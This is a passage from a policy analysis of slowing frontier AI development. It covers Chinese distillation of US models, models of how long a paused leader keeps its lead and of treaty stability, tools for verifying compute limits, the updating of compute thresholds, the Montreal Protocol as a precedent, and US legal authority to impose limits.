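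Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

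A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. When American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete.

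The evidence is good enough to conclude that distillation helps Chinese companies, but nobody has shown how much. Even if it helps them only a little, chips might give the US some room to slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the US couldn't. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have little more than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project that had all of China's.

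### Why a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how a six-month lead could take a year to disappear. In Gan's model, the trailing country advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both countries advance ten points a month, which makes the lead six months. The follower gets two of its ten points from its own research and eight from diffusion. Then the leader stops. By the time the gap has fallen to 30 points, diffusion adds only four points a month, and near the end the follower has almost nothing left to copy. It takes about 12 months to catch up. If all ten points had come from its own research, it would have taken six. The general formula, for constant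 research speed, is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

G is the gap, a is the follower's own monthly progress, and d is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month (2/15 in the example).

Gan started from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, so his result doesn't confirm it. Taking that year and the six-month lead as given, he worked out that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress. If it supplied only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. The dispute over distillation therefore matters a great deal to how long a US pause could last, although diffusion also includes copied algorithms and stolen secrets. Making copying harder would also delay the follower. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

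A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the scenario, the leader could do this with less than 1% of its compute, although the follower would still get closer.

The timing of a slowdown matters when a rival keeps racing. Gan finds that compute floors reduce the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 41%, while a lag on the models used for research raises it to 87% and a risk ceiling to 97%. The lag and the ceiling slow the leader mainly at high capability, where a less careful follower can then catch up. These numbers assume that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes the race, so they are rough at best. Still, slowing down late in the process is much less attractive if only one country does it.

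### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but one might secretly restart its research. Each country's response window is the time it has to discover this and restart its own research before the other gains a decisive advantage.

The follower's compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. An inspector who took ten months to find a secret programme would discover one begun at the start of the agreement before the follower caught up, but not one begun a year later, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

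More monitoring can compensate for a shorter window, but only while both governments think it is worthwhile. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A country caught in time ends up in the open race, so cheating no longer beats cooperating on average once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. With a 12-month window, monitoring must expose a secret programme within an average of 31 months to reach that chance. With a 6.9-month window, the average must fall to 18 months, and that much monitoring uses up everything a country gains by cooperating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, after which the two countries would no longer agree to continue.

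Cheating can count as "deterred" even when inspectors would miss most cheats. At the 32% level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a better chance of catching cheats would have to pay for more monitoring from the start.

The 18.9-month figure also depends on several assumptions. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. He also assumed that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, that a country can restart its research immediately, and that the leader's own secret programme would always need 12 months to become decisive. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives very different answers.

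| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

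Safety research helps the agreement last longer because it makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay for more monitoring.

Another assumption is that passing the leader's frozen level would give the follower a decisive advantage, for instance because a country could use even a temporary lead against its rival. In the example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule in month 36 and still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would not give the follower a decisive advantage.

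Gan's payoffs also make a race much less dangerous than it is in his own scenario. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it. Safety research makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable after about six months, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement might therefore be weakest in its first few months, when governments would probably feel safest about it.

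These figures are a problem for plans for a long pause while data centres keep growing, though they are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the US and China pause for five years. It recognises that unused chips could act as "dry tinder" if an agreement collapsed, and suggests "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also held the number of chips steady would stop it from shrinking. Such a treaty would keep the overhang smaller too, but it would limit the chips available to hospitals, weather forecasters and everyone else who uses AI for something other than building frontier models.

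## Can compliance be checked, and can the rule be updated in time?

An agreement between rival countries lasts only while inspectors can find a secret programme before it gives the country running it an advantage. Compliance with a domestic law is easier to check, because the government knows which companies to watch and can send inspectors into them. In both cases, what inspectors need to see depends on what the rule limits.

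| The rule limits | What an inspector has to see | Who can see it now | How ready the means are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | How many chips ran, for how long, and which earlier models contributed | The company and its cloud provider | Records exist, but independent meters don't |
| Research compute | How the company divides its chips between customers and its own work | The company, and auditors with an employee's access | Records exist, but doubtful cases are hard to sort |
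| Research activity | Code, experiments and the tasks people give to AI models | Colleagues and embedded auditors | Interviews and whistleblowers are ready; automatic screening isn't |
| Capability | Test results for unreleased models | The company, and testers it lets in | Tests are ready but imprecise |
| Risk | Plans, safeguards and incidents | The company, and assessors it lets in | Written reviews exist, without numbers |

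A binding rule has a problem if auditors need the company's permission to enter. METR has had an employee's level of access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's proposal, one reader said that a company can cooperate while the findings do it no harm, then restrict access once an audit threatens a training run. Another replied that banking dealt with this decades ago. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter, so they can arrive unannounced and the bank can't really refuse. The same arrangement is technically possible for AI companies, but it would require a law.

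Checking a domestic rule may depend more on people than on devices. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its compute. That is plausible for large violations. If a company was supposed to cut its research share from 50% to 5% and cut it only to 30%, hundreds of people would have to keep quiet. If it cut the share to 7%, most of its staff probably wouldn't notice the violation, and auditors would have to find it in the records. The group also suggests using AI systems as auditors, since their memory can be wiped after they read a company's secrets.

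### Records, meters and chips

Today's compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the US or the UK. The paper rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI hardware, from ones governments could use today to ones that exist only as ideas.

Most of the compliance checks that are ready to use are ordinary. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Inspectors can visit data centres. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though only where nobody was trying to mislead it. But a cloud provider can monitor only its own customers, and a company that owns its chips has no provider to report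 on it.

Power meters have made the most progress this year. In April, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often they would raise a false alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had done so by October. Its method relies on the rhythm in a site's power use when chips work in step to train a model. In simulations of a site that claimed to be only serving users, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided that nobody tried to disguise the training. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

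They also tried eight ways an operator might hide training. Only one worked, and a full day of readings still caught at least 87% of the runs, with false alarms for one run in a thousand. If that rate applied to every site every day, a regulator watching 1,000 honest data centres would get about one false alarm a day, which a team of inspectors could handle. In small experiments, an operator hiding its training needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model, so a company that escaped detection would still have slowed itself down.

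These are simulations, and a real data centre may be messier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that a real Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference and other work.

A meter of this kind would help most with a cap on training runs. It would help less with a cap on research compute, because much of that compute now goes to inference. Running a model to write a company's own code presumably looks the same on a power meter as running it for a customer. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to trace the results to a paying customer, for instance with devices that monitor the data centre's network connections. The AI Futures Project mentions such devices and warns that carelessly designed ones could expose users' conversations.

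The most precise tools are the furthest from being ready. An AI chip could count its own operations and report the total in a form that its owner can't alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, not for proving compliance to a government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen more than 400-fold after five and a half years. Chips can also run a program in a sealed area and prove to an outsider what ran there, without revealing the code. At the time of Ansari's survey, this worked for only one AI chip at a time, while frontier training uses many thousands.

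Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. This matters less for a law that applies only to American companies, since the government can learn a lot from inspectors, auditors and billing records without special chips. For a treaty, one way to save time would be to add equipment to existing data centres instead of waiting for new chips. Cankaya sketches such a system for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and asks engineers to point out mistakes, so the design is still some way from ready to install.

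The IFP wants industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to develop these tools together and to build one fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every 15 hours in 2026.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

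All of these methods assume the inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing an international agreement into three jobs: stopping known sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to known sites, and finding chips that nobody declared. They then examine how each job changes as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, and define the "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a measure stops working.

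They expect the first two jobs to stay manageable. If inspectors can't tell what a known site is doing, they can cut its power. New chips are traceable because few companies make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large sites covers only 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI never intended it to cover them all.

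Satellite images can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment, but only if the site is large. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in these images found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. The table shows what an observer could notice at each size and how long the chips would take to reach two of the proposed caps. It assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, but real training runs are usually two or three times slower.

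| Site, in H100 equivalents | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment far too big for the building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | More than 300 years |

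A cap of 10^27 operations, as Aguirre proposes, looks checkable because anyone who wanted to exceed it in secret within a few months would need a site of around 100,000 chips, which is hard to hide. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 is harder to check because a site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed it in under two weeks. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites is meant to prevent this, but it works only if inspectors can find the chips that countries don't declare at the start.

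Satellite monitoring stops working below about 10^26 operations, which is what 10,000 chips can do in four months at full speed. That is a tenth of Aguirre's cap. If the cap has to fall to match improving methods, it will reach that level in about two years if methods improve threefold a year, and in one year if they improve tenfold. Better methods therefore weaken a cap in two ways, by making legal runs more capable and by forcing the regulator to lower the cap towards a level that satellites can't check.

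Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, especially with help from informants. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is. They also don't cover how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do after finding a violation.

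### When a measure parts from its purpose

A rule can stop working even if everyone obeys it. Lawmakers often can't limit what they care about, so they limit something related that is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it governance misspecification when the substitute no longer serves the rule's purpose. The rule still binds people, but it stops harmless activity, misses harmful activity, or both.

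American controls on exporting supercomputers show how this happens. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. In 1991, it defined a supercomputer as a machine that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and kept raising it, including three times in 2000. It eventually reached 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure.

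By then the measure itself had failed. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could buy the parts, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government nevertheless kept the old measure until 2006.

Officials could fix the first problem by changing a number, but the second required a different measure. AI rules face both problems. Regulators might need to lower a cap of 10^25 operations as algorithms improve, but changing the number would not help if inference or better data became the main source of progress. A pacing law therefore needs a way to change what it counts, as well as a power to adjust the cap.

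We should expect much more resistance to updating a pacing rule than to updating the supercomputer limit, even if the law gives officials full power to do it. The supercomputer limit had to rise, which companies welcomed because they could sell more, but a cap on training has to fall, and each cut would make somebody's planned model illegal.

### Four ways to keep a limit current

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the European Commission delegated power to change the threshold of 10^25 operations as technology develops, without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

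The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power on the threshold. The figure was still 10^25 in April 2026, when Ansari cited a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act sets no formula that would force a change. A delay of a few years may be harmless for a filter, since leaving it too low mostly creates extra paperwork, but the same delay under a cap would let capability rise every month.

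American agencies usually move more slowly. An ordinary rule requires a draft, public comments and written answers, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimates that this takes 12 to 24 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 9-fold if methods improve threefold a year, and 10- to 100-fold if they improve tenfold a year.

Agencies can act faster when they treat something as urgent. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed and sold new chips that complied with the rules. In October 2023, the Commerce Department announced a rule covering the new chips and put it into force within a week. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". But the two rules were a year apart, so most of the delay came before the announcement.

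A second approach is an automatic schedule that lowers the cap by a fixed percentage each year. Lawmakers don't have to find the political courage for each cut, and companies can plan ahead. But an error in the assumed rate of progress compounds. If lawmakers assume that methods improve threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, the cap is about 11 times too loose after two years and 37 times after three. Nardo's 2023 schedule erred in the other direction and now allows far less compute than frontier models already use.

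Lawmakers could also write a standard without numbers. The Sherman Act, the basis of American competition law, bans combinations "in restraint of trade" and leaves the details to the courts. A pacing law could forbid development faster than a company can manage safely, and let an agency decide what that means. Such a standard would cover methods invented after the law passed. But a company about to spend billions on a training run wants to know beforehand whether it is legal, and if the agency can decide only afterwards, the model will already exist. The agency would also face most of the problems of a risk ceiling, since reasonable experts would disagree about what is safe.

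The fourth remedy is an expiry date. It forces Congress to reconsider the law, which is useful because agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. An expiry date works well for a reporting law but is risky for a cap, because companies could use the whole overhang at once if Congress failed to renew the cap in time. It would be safer to keep the law in force and let only the number expire, with a stricter number taking effect automatically unless the regulator sets a new one. Companies would then have a reason to help the regulator measure progress, since delay would reduce the compute they could use.

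The best design probably combines these approaches. A schedule would lower the cap by default, a regulator could change the rate when the evidence justified it, and a statement of purpose in the law would help courts decide whether a new kind of training counts. The limit would then no longer loosen if nobody acted, though the regulator's estimates would be no better.

### How the ozone treaty does it

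The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, solved a similar problem unusually well. It had to limit many chemicals that could replace one another, so it gives each a weight based on how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. The refrigerant CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and the related CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so ten tonnes of CFC-115 use up as much of a country's allowance as six tonnes of CFC-11. A country can switch between chemicals in the same group, but switching helps it meet its limit only if the weighted total falls.

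The protocol also has two procedures for change. To tighten the limit on a chemical already on the list, the parties seek consensus and can vote if they don't reach it. The decision binds every party, normally after six months, and no country has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1987, developed countries had agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. By 1992, the parties had used the first procedure to move to a complete phase-out by 1996.

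The slow procedure was a weakness. Many companies replaced the banned chemicals with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. HFCs weren't on the list, so limiting them required an amendment, which the parties didn't agree on until 2016.

A treaty on AI could copy the two procedures fairly easily, but the weights would be much harder to copy. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, and chemists can measure how much. An extra unit of inference is far more valuable for formal proofs than for most language tasks. Its value has also changed within a few years, whereas new research doesn't make a chemical more harmful.

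A deeper difficulty is that the protocol adds up weighted quantities. That makes sense for ozone because the damage from two chemicals is roughly the sum of the damage from each. But AI inputs partly multiply each other's effects. In the Hex experiments, for instance, no fixed weight for search could have suited both the weak agents and the near-perfect ones.

CFC emissions can also be detected in the atmosphere, a record that no country controls, but there is nothing similar for secret AI training runs. In 2018, scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and others later traced much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China.

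Negotiators could still agree on rough weights without measuring them. Aguirre's counting rule, for example, adds the compute used to generate synthetic data to a new model's total at full value. Such weights would often be wrong, and an expert panel would have to revise them every few months, whereas the Montreal Protocol's panels report about every four years.

### Who could impose a limit in the United States?

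The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing today, but says some of its proposals, including an agency with the power to compel audits, might need Congress to act. Several lawyers and policy researchers doubt that the president could do much alone.

The president would need a law that already grants the power, and the usual candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make AI developers report on large training runs and safety tests. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the act doesn't suit even a requirement that developers let the government test models before release. Congress wrote it to get factories to supply what the military needed, and its power to collect information is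 mainly for finding weak points in supply chains. Parts of Biden's order also went beyond the act, according to a Mercatus Center brief.

Another candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which presidents impose sanctions. Ball and Frazier dismiss it quickly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post has since cited *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The commenter expects judges to be just as sceptical if a president uses the Defense Production Act to make data centres do less, because nobody has used either law to slow a technology.

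The case for using existing powers rests partly on a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memo says that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but that the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency powers might achieve some of the same goals.

The better argument rests on what the government has already done. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system to give the government early access to powerful models, and ruled out any mandatory licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order cites no statute, and that courts would quickly block a compulsory version without one. Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and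 it then made the request that delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system "voluntary" in name only.

So the government can put a lot of pressure on AI companies without a new law, but all of this pressure was about who may use a finished model. Export law covers what a company sends abroad or shares with foreigners, and it would be a strange basis for limiting how many chips a company in Texas devotes to research. The pressure is also hard for outsiders to check. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by 13 October the administration still hadn't published its framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covers. A president could use such a system to favour one company over another, a danger that makes the AI Futures Project wary of discretion.

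A limit on research compute would cost a company far more than a delayed launch, so at least one company would probably sue, and on present evidence it would have a good chance of winning. Existing law might be more useful for voluntary pacing. Ball and Frazier mention that the Defense Production Act lets the government arrange agreements between companies that competition law might otherwise forbid. If companies are sincere when they say they want to slow down together, the Act might remove one of their obstacles, though any of them could still leave the agreement.

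A binding rule therefore almost certainly needs Congress, and readers disagree about how long that would take. The same commenter estimates four to six years to get an enforceable rule, counting the bill, a new agency and its first regulations. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost two years after the financial crash of September 2008 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after Enron collapsed, even though both laws responded to visible disasters. Another reader replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic.

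Both are right about their own examples. Congress can act in days when it is frightened, but it then passes whatever text is available. It could shorten the process by writing the first limit into the law, so that companies had to comply before any agency had finished its regulations. Someone would have to draft the limit, the definitions and the auditors' powers in advance. In September, when the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found Congress divided and major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.
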